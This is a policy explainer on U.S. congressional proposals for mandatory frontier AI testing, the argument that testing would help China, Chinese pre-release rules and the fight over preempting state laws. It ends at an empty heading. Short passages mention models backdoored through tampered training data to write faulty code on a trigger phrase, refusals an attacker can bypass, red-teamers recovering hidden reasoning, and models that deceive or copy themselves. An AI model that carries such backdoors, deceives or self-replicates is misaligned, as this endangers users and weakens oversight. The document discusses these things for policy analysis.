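# Mandatory AI Model Testing in Congress and the Argument from Competition with China

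## How a testing mandate becomes law, and what kinds there are

No U.S. federal law requires AI developers to submit their most capable models for testing, and no statute was written to let the government hold back a model because testers found it dangerous. When the Congressional Research Service published *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, Congress had passed only narrower provisions on AI. As of early December 2026, it still has not given any agency broad authority over how companies develop AI.

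For now, AI companies cooperate by choice. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as having auditors assess safety. Many members of Congress want to change this. Their proposals range from mandatory incident reports to a "kill switch" for models that slip out of control, but they have reached no clear consensus on which ideas belong in a final law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers convenes in January 2027, but Trump, who has objected to anything that could hinder the industry, will still be able to veto what it passes.

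### The path through Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a House bill that combines outside audits with emergency orders against dangerous models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The Speaker of the House sends a new bill to every committee whose subject it touches. A committee can hold hearings, rewrite the text and vote to advance the bill, but most bills get no committee action. The FRONTIER Act went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), an entry in a bill-tracking database.

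This stage is harder for a broad bill. Obernolte and Trahan started with a single 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have gone to as many as eight committees, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). They split it into separate bills, eleven of which cleared the House Science Committee over the summer. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

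A bill passes the House with a majority of the members voting, but the majority party's leaders decide which bills get a vote. That is why 107 Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson in September asking him to cancel a recess and take up AI safeguards. The Senate also passes bills by a simple majority, but senators must first end debate, which takes 60 of the 100 votes. Democrats will hold 56 seats in January, so even a united party will need four Republicans. Bills on subjects close to AI can get that many votes. On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permitting and the electricity costs of data centers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), though amendments and a final vote still lay ahead.

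Once both chambers have passed identical text, the president can sign it or veto it. If he does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law as long as Congress is still in session. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A testing bill that Trump opposes therefore needs 67 senators, instead of the 60 it would need if he tolerated it, and a large bloc of House Republicans.

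A bill has to complete this process within one two-year Congress. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill still pending then expires. To continue, sponsors must reintroduce the bill under a new number, often before committees with new chairs, and earlier approvals no longer count. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have set up a federal office to review frontier models for safety, was introduced on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. Another bill, on federal AI standards, passed the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024 but still expired. Its sponsors reintroduced it on February 26, 2026, more than a year into the next Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

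This makes it appealing to use a must-pass bill, one that Congress passes every year whatever else it fails to do. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy and usually reaches its final vote in December. An amendment to it needs no floor time of its own, and a president who dislikes the amendment can block it only by vetoing the whole defense bill. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes provisions in the 2026 defense act on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were trying that month to attach limits on chip exports to the next defense act. But a few party and committee leaders negotiate the final text in private and can drop a provision without a vote on it. Rules about military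 or foreign threats also fit a defense bill more easily than general rules for AI companies do.

### Which models a bill would cover

The bills target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, rather than every chatbot. Most of them identify these models by a compute threshold, a minimum amount of calculation used in training. The common figure is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that state laws on frontier AI use the same number.

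A compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and so know whether the law applies before anyone has measured what the model can do. But computation is only a stand-in for danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, and models that the law should cover start to fall below a fixed threshold. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation, which would exempt some models, but not lower it to cover smaller ones. It also sets thresholds for company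 size, with its heaviest duties falling on developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

The alternative is to measure ability directly. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking skills and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered." Such a test tracks the danger more closely, at least for hacking, but a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered and has to ask the government.

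### Five kinds of rule

Rules for frontier models come in five broad kinds. The table lists them in order of strength, meaning how far each lets the government intervene in what a developer does with its product.

| Kind of rule | Who acts | When | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | The developer offers the model and government staff test it | Before release, if the developer agrees | The release goes ahead |
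| Required disclosure | The developer publishes or files safety information | By the day of release, and after incidents | The duty stands, but nobody enforces it |
| Required outside audit | A private auditor examines the developer | On a regular cycle, such as once a year | Audits go on, unless auditors need a government license |
| Government pre-release review | An agency tests the model | Before release | The release waits, or goes ahead by default approval, depending on the statute |
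| Power to stop a model | An official or a court issues an order | Whenever the legal level of danger is met | The model stays in use |

A hypothetical release shows how the kinds of mandate differ in practice. Northmere, a fictional company, has used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model and plans to release it on May 3, 2027. In the company's own tests, the model could break into software that hospitals rely on. Northmere has trained it to refuse such requests and believes the refusals hold, but a skilled attacker can get around them in an afternoon.

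Under a voluntary system, Northmere decides whether to give the government access to its model. In his order, Trump asks agencies to design a framework in which developers give them access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. If Northmere takes part, government testers may well find the weakness in April. Northmere could then fix it or still release the model unchanged on May 3, since the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

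Much of the government's voluntary testing falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began in 2023, under President Biden, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on June 3, 2025, in a U.S. Department of Commerce statement (2025). By May 2026 the office had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, as CNA reported in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. But CAISI has no basis in statute, so an administration can reshape it at will, and neither the government nor the companies have a legal duty to act on its findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* stresses.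 The House Science Committee approved a bill to write the office into law on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The office may have been renamed again since then. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

A disclosure rule requires Northmere to publish what it knows. The FRONTIER Act would require a report with the developer's risk assessments and their results "before, or concurrently with" release, so outsiders might first read it on the morning of May 3, when the model is already online. Northmere would report, truthfully as far as it knew, that the refusals had passed its tests. The bill would penalize knowingly false statements, but not reasonable mistakes made in good faith. This process would not find the weakness in time,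 but it would leave a public record that researchers can check and that a regulator or court can later use against the company. If an attacker then causes serious harm, Northmere would also have to report the incident within 72 hours.

An audit brings in someone the company does not control, but auditors usually review the developer's procedures as a whole and on a fixed schedule. If Northmere's yearly audit took place in January, the model could be on sale for eight months before the auditor returns. An auditor who checks only whether Northmere followed its own safety plan will also pass the company for following a poor plan. The FRONTIER Act therefore adds a stricter requirement for the very largest developers. They must hire a licensed independent verification organization, which judges whether their safeguards are good enough and reports at least every six months. This duty begins a year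 after the Commerce Department first licenses an organization with room for clients, so it would never take effect if the department issued no licenses.

The first kind of rule that might make Northmere wait is government review before release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026. The bill would give the NSA 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. To keep its release date, Northmere would have to hand the model over by April 3. If the NSA found the weakness, Northmere would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the agency asked for more time, the date could slip to June 2. If the agency never finished, Northmere could release the model anyway, because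 the bill provides for default approval. Under a statute without that clause, an unfinished review would block release indefinitely. The clause therefore determines whether a staff shortage at the agency exposes the public to an unexamined model or keeps the developer waiting.

A power to stop a model lets the government act after other safeguards have failed. Say Northmere releases on schedule and on May 20 criminals start using the model against hospitals. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order issued that day would lapse after 45 days, on July 4, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes another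 House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security a comparable power. Under both bills, the model keeps running until an official decides to act.

### Testing without blocking, and blocking without testing

A law can make testing mandatory without giving the government power to block a model that does badly. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to join a testing program at the Energy Department and to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. Nobody could release a covered model without complying, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would send each developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no pass mark. A developer that complied could learn that its safeguards can be defeated in an afternoon and still legally release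 the model the next morning under this bill.

The government can also block a model without a testing law, and it has already done so. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the controls at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act also don't depend on a test, since Crowell & Moring describe them as a response to catastrophic incidents that a system causes.

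Other bills tie testing to government action. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA review that finds a problem can also hold up the model's release. The FRONTIER Act ties them more loosely. A verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary then decides whether to issue an order.

The two elements affect a developer very differently. A test that never delays a release takes up staff time and exposes some trade secrets. A review that must finish before release can take weeks out of a model's time on the market, and a suspension can take the model off the market altogether. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who wants safety rules, told Saxena that the objection he hears to them is competition with China. The lost weeks matter most to that objection.

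## The argument that testing would help China win

The competition argument is the claim that binding rules on American AI developers would let China catch up or take the lead. Applied to a testing mandate, it has four premises:

- Testing delays American models.
- Delay narrows the American lead over China.
- A smaller lead harms American security or prosperity.
- China will not bind its own developers.

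The conclusion depends on all four. A test that causes no delay cannot narrow the lead, and if both countries held their models back equally, the lead would stay about the same.

On May 8, 2025, at a hearing on the AI race, Senate Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how harmful it would be to make developers get government approval first, as Cruz believed Europe did. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous." Later that month the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

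Trump said something similar after hosting China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that American labs must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Some people who want AI development to slow down also accept part of the argument. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slow down more than that, he expects projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead.

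Most of these statements are about policies that go much further than testing. Vance answered a question about a pause, and Amodei wrote about "pacing," which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Only Cruz's question was about approval before release, which some of the bills in Congress would require in some form. A 30-day examination of a finished model may slow American developers far less than a pause would, so its effect needs a separate estimate.

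### What 30 or 60 days would cost

The harm from a delay depends on how fast models are improving. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours, though the model may finish in minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

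At that pace, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) during a delay of *d* days. The table shows this growth for three delays. The last column subtracts the full delay from an American lead of seven months, a common estimate.

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length | Lead left out of seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.27 | 1.2 times | About 6 months |
| 60 days | 0.55 | 1.5 times | About 5 months |
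| 180 days | 1.64 | 3.1 times | About 1 month |

Suppose Northmere, the fictional developer from the previous section, has a model ready on April 3 with a horizon of 24 hours. If it has to wait until May 3, the best new models will have a horizon of about 29 hours by then. If the reviewing agency takes a 30-day extension, to June 2, they will have reached 35 hours. But Northmere's American rivals would go through the same review, so the delay would mostly put it at a disadvantage against developers outside the law's reach.

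These factors are an upper bound if Northmere keeps training during the review. The formula treats each day of waiting as a day without progress, but the engineers can keep building the next model while the government examines this one. Only the public release is delayed by 30 days. The delay also does not accumulate from one model to the next. If every model waits 30 days, the tenth is still only 30 days late.

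Some of the delay from mandatory testing would happen anyway. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months before releasing them. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR, while examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks this year, saw test scores for three models better than any available to the public. A government review might not delay a release if it ran alongside the company's own tests during those months, but it would add its full length if it could start only after those tests were finished.

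The table can also understate how far testing would set a developer back. If the developer had to halt work on its next model until the current one cleared review, the delays would accumulate. With four models a year and 30 days of review for each, it would lose 120 days of progress annually. This is about 1.1 doublings, so it would fall behind by another factor of two every year.

A ban on using a model inside the company during review could have a similar effect, because developers now use their models to build the next ones. METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, and that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI doing research work. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind the 80 percent figure. A bill would interfere directly with this source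 of progress only if it restricted internal use as well as public release.

Reviews can also take longer than planned. If testers find a serious weakness, the developer may need weeks to repair the model, and the agency may then want to examine it again. Any estimate of the mandate's burden should include this time, although in such cases the testers have also found a danger that the test was meant to detect.

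Time horizons may not be the right measure. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's method with data from inside two AI companies. At a success rate of 80 percent, models handled real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) were 33 to 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that is right, a month's delay means losing less practical usefulness than the factor of 1.2 implies.

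### How far behind Chinese models are

A common measure of the American lead in AI is how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so researchers can count the months between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to do so. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk.

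The latest comparisons are close to that figure or show a wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Epoch put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. Part of this difference exists because the firm recently changed how it calculates the index, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' scores. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the best American systems, according to Inc. Russia.

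Bloomberg Intelligence reached a very different result in October, as The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports. It put the best Chinese models only 3 percent behind, down from 9 percent in May and about 15 percent earlier in the year. The figure compares scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. But a gap in points on one test does not convert into months. Two models can score almost the same on questions both can handle and still differ greatly on harder work. Only three of the top fifteen models on LiveBench were Chinese, and the Artificial Analysis index, which covers a wider range of tests, shows a gap of 28 percent. The estimates in months are a better guide to what a delay would do, because the delay is also measured in months.

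The published figures probably understate the lead a little. Epoch dates models by their public release, and American labs hold models back longer than Chinese labs, which tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds about two months for this, bringing the lead to nine. Trump's estimate, "at least a year, maybe a year and a half," is higher than all of these. If he is right, a review would use up a smaller share of the lead than the published figures suggest. With a lead of seven months, a 30-day delay would use up a seventh of it at most, and a 60-day delay less than a third.

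### Whether China would keep its pace

Chinese developers partly depend on American models, but the table's last column assumes that they would improve just as quickly if those models came out later. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 1, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. The post separates the capabilities that China builds with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

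ChinaTalk tries to quantify this dependence. It starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this advantage alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs gain slightly more than this from following behind, because they can also buy training materials more cheaply a few months after American labs have paid full price for them.

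Chinese labs can't distill an American model until they can use it. If American developers held every model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh material, and ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap would probably hold steady or might even widen. It also concludes that direct limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead, though probably not eliminate it. A testing mandate that applies only at release would therefore sacrifice less of the lead than those limits would.

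The strength of this argument depends on how much Chinese labs learn from released models, since delaying a release would not stop them from using smuggled chips or stolen research. American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests its defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If such defenses last, a delay will slow Chinese labs less and shrink the American lead more. But the lead should also be longer to begin with, because Chinese labs would catch up less through distillation.

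ChinaTalk doubts that the defenses will hold. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and the steps a model takes while writing software remain visible even when the developer hides its reasoning. Chinese labs also appear to have copied the most in software. One campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks. Still, the estimate of 6.5 months rests on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's published experiments with distillation. It is a good reason to think that subtracting the whole delay from the lead overstates the loss, but it's too uncertain to show that the loss would be zero.

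### How large a lead is enough

Even if a test shortened the American lead by a few weeks, opponents of testing would have to explain what harm follows. Bessent argues that if Chinese tools help attackers, Americans need better tools to stop them. Delay does real harm when the model under review would be useful to defenders, which is a reason to give hospitals or software companies early access during the review. But his argument does not show that a six-month lead is much more dangerous than a seven-month lead.

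The commercial harm is easier to see. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A 60-day hold on those releases would have kept Kimi K3 near the top for most of that time, even if the American labs had been as far ahead internally. Customers choose among the models they can buy. ChinaTalk accepts that delays would hurt American companies but doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese ones.

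Companies have made this commercial version of the competition argument. Around the time of Kimi K3's release, twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They warned that restrictions would push innovation abroad and let China lead the field, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The letter did not concern testing, and a short review is much milder than a restriction on publishing models. But developers cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it, so a check before release matters more for these models than for closed ones.

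Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. None had a clear answer. Qian concludes from the policies aimed at slowing China that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better." If no lead is ever large enough, the competition argument will rule out a 30-day test whether the lead is seven months or two years.

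Qian traces this partly to a habit of treating any Chinese strength as evidence that China is about to win, and argues that fear of losing makes people overreact to such selective evidence. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power does not make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Well-known researchers have also returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

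The analysis covers arguments in circulation and conversations on one trip to Washington, but it does not count how often members of Congress talk about a race or show that such talk changes their votes. Some of the worries are also more reasonable than Qian's treatment suggests. For example, if China is better at putting AI to use across its economy, the quality of its best model may matter less than the American lead implies, though a few weeks' delay at the frontier would then matter less too.

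### What China requires before release

Chinese developers already need clearance before they launch many products. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers a service to the public that could sway public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the process. Companies that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China are exempt.

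The assessment deals mostly with content. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. The company prepares a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. China therefore has a pass mark, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill lacks, but a model that can break into hospital software could still meet it.

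Chinese authorities have paid some attention to more severe dangers. The 2024 standard tells developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. A voluntary framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control over AI. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 call for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but they also set no specific test.

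Beijing may soon have to decide whether that is enough. Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills alarmed the White House, had no Chinese equivalent in the summer of 2026, but Z.ai's cofounder Jie Tang predicted one by the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Xi would then license such a model, restrict access to it or release it freely. Chinese models still fell short in cybersecurity in late November, according to Tom's Hardware, so Beijing may not face this decision yet.

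China already makes its AI developers wait for official clearance before release, and its companies have come close to the frontier under that system. This is some evidence that such review is compatible with fast progress. The premise that China will not bind its developers is therefore too simple, though it is right about the kind of testing Congress is discussing. No published Chinese rule requires a developer to prove, before release, that its model can't help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid.

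### What Trump and Xi agreed

China's willingness to accept limits also came up in two meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026. Before the first, in Washington on September 24, lawmakers and AI industry leaders urged Trump to seek a safety framework with Xi. Trump ruled that out on the day of the meeting. In a social media post about "Super Intelligence," his preferred name for AI, he wrote that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is," that China felt the same way, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). At the White House, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

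Two days later, the two governments announced that they had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, CBS News reports. Bessent had discussed these ideas with his Chinese counterpart earlier that week. An incident channel could stop a misunderstanding from turning into a crisis, but it is useful only after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't require either country to examine a model before release.

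Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance.

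The talks therefore neither confirm nor do much to weaken the premise that China will not bind itself. The written commitments cover communication, and the military understanding covers how armed forces use AI, not what companies may release. Before the first meeting began, Trump declined to negotiate limits on development, so nobody learned whether Xi would have accepted any. This may not matter much for a modest testing law. If ChinaTalk is right about release delays, the United States can adopt such a law on its own without giving up its lead.

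### The rivalry as a reason to test

Supporters of testing can also cite the rivalry with China as a reason for it. At a House hearing on Chinese AI in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, argued that neither country's AI should be released until people know it is safe. The national security argument is that an untested American model can help China, because others can copy it, tamper with it or use it against American targets.

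Copying is the best documented of these dangers. The Korea Times reports that on September 8, 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Testers can measure how well a model resists this. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says that its red-teamers, who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, once recovered a model's hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts, and that new defenses cut that rate to under 1 percent. A mandate could require every frontier developer to run such a test before opening its model to millions of users.

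Sabotage is harder to find. Someone who tampered with the training data could make a model behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then write faulty code. Examiners with access to the data and the model's weights would be more likely than customers to notice this, but they could easily miss it. Testing also carries a risk if a developer has to give its weights to the government, because spies then have a second copy to steal. A testing law that did not address the security of the government's computers could make theft more likely. Examining a model also does nothing to protect the developer's servers.

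An accident could also delay AI companies far longer than a review would. After Mythos's capabilities became clear, the White House created what ChinaTalk quotes as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." Anthropic could not have planned for the forced withdrawal of its two models in June the way a company can plan for a 30-day review. If a released model caused a real disaster, the government might well order a longer halt for the whole industry. Any estimate of the time lost to testing should therefore include the time testing might save. This argument is a political judgment, not based on measurement, and it holds only if testers would catch the danger in time.

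When asked to choose between caution and speed, voters tend to choose caution. In the summer of 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, asked Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI." Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75 percent preferred the careful approach. On a question that mentioned China, half of the respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and "aggressive testing requirements," while 23 percent wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible to outpace China.

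The institute's wording helped its side by describing the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. But Gallup found a similar preference in spring 2025, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to win the technology competition with China. In that survey, 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules. Gallup's question did not mention China, and neither poll asked about a delay as short as 30 or 60 days. The polls also do not show how many people would change their vote over the issue, which a member of Congress under pressure from the industry would want to know.

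## The fight over overriding state AI laws

Congress has not regulated frontier models, but some states have, and AI companies have spent much of the past two years asking Congress to preempt those state laws, meaning to override them with federal law. In early 2025, supporters of preemption offered almost nothing in return. By June 2026, a bipartisan draft bill proposed an exchange in which frontier developers would accept federal audits and reporting duties, and states would lose the power to impose their own.

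### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans began by putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's 2025 budget bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea the year before, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Cruz promoted the ban at the May hearing where he asked Altman about government approval. Altman told him it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of rules, according to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025).

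A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the ban could pass without Democratic votes. But Senate rules keep out provisions that are mainly about policy rather than money. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband subsidies, and the Senate parliamentarian accepted that version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Supporters said that states with heavy AI rules would lose access only to a new $500 million fund. Democrats thought the wording would also let the Commerce Department take back part of the $42.45 billion already in the program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

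Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the plan. Republican Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky wrote to Majority Leader John Thune in late June asking him to drop it, PYMNTS (2025) reported.

The Republican rebels' reasons had little to do with frontier models. Blackburn said states had protected children online and shielded musicians from AI imitations, while Congress had passed nothing. Hawley objected that the ban would stop states from protecting people's personal data and artists' work, according to NOTUS. Conservative activists also distrusted the technology companies, which they accused of stifling speech during the pandemic. One of them, Mike Davis, called the ban "AI amnesty." Thierer himself blamed the defeat on Republican "animus surrounding Big Tech."

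On the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn worked out a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. Critics replied that states would still lose any rule that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn backed out less than 24 hours after making the deal, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to delete the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 before dawn on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no.

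The margin exaggerates how united the Senate was. Cruz voted to delete his own proposal, and he said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the ban, also thought the ban still had a chance only hours before the vote. Once the deal collapsed, senators who favored preemption had little reason to vote publicly for a measure that was going to fail.

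The vote is also poor evidence of support for testing. Senators were deciding whether to penalize states for having AI laws, and a senator could oppose that penalty while also opposing any federal test. The opposing coalition stretched from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee release *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Such different groups can agree to block a ban without agreeing on what should replace it. Some opponents did want federal rules. Hawley later introduced a testing bill with Blumenthal, and Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, called for limited federal guardrails on national security. The vote does show that enough Republicans distrust the industry to defeat a priority of their own leaders.

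### The defense bill and the executive order

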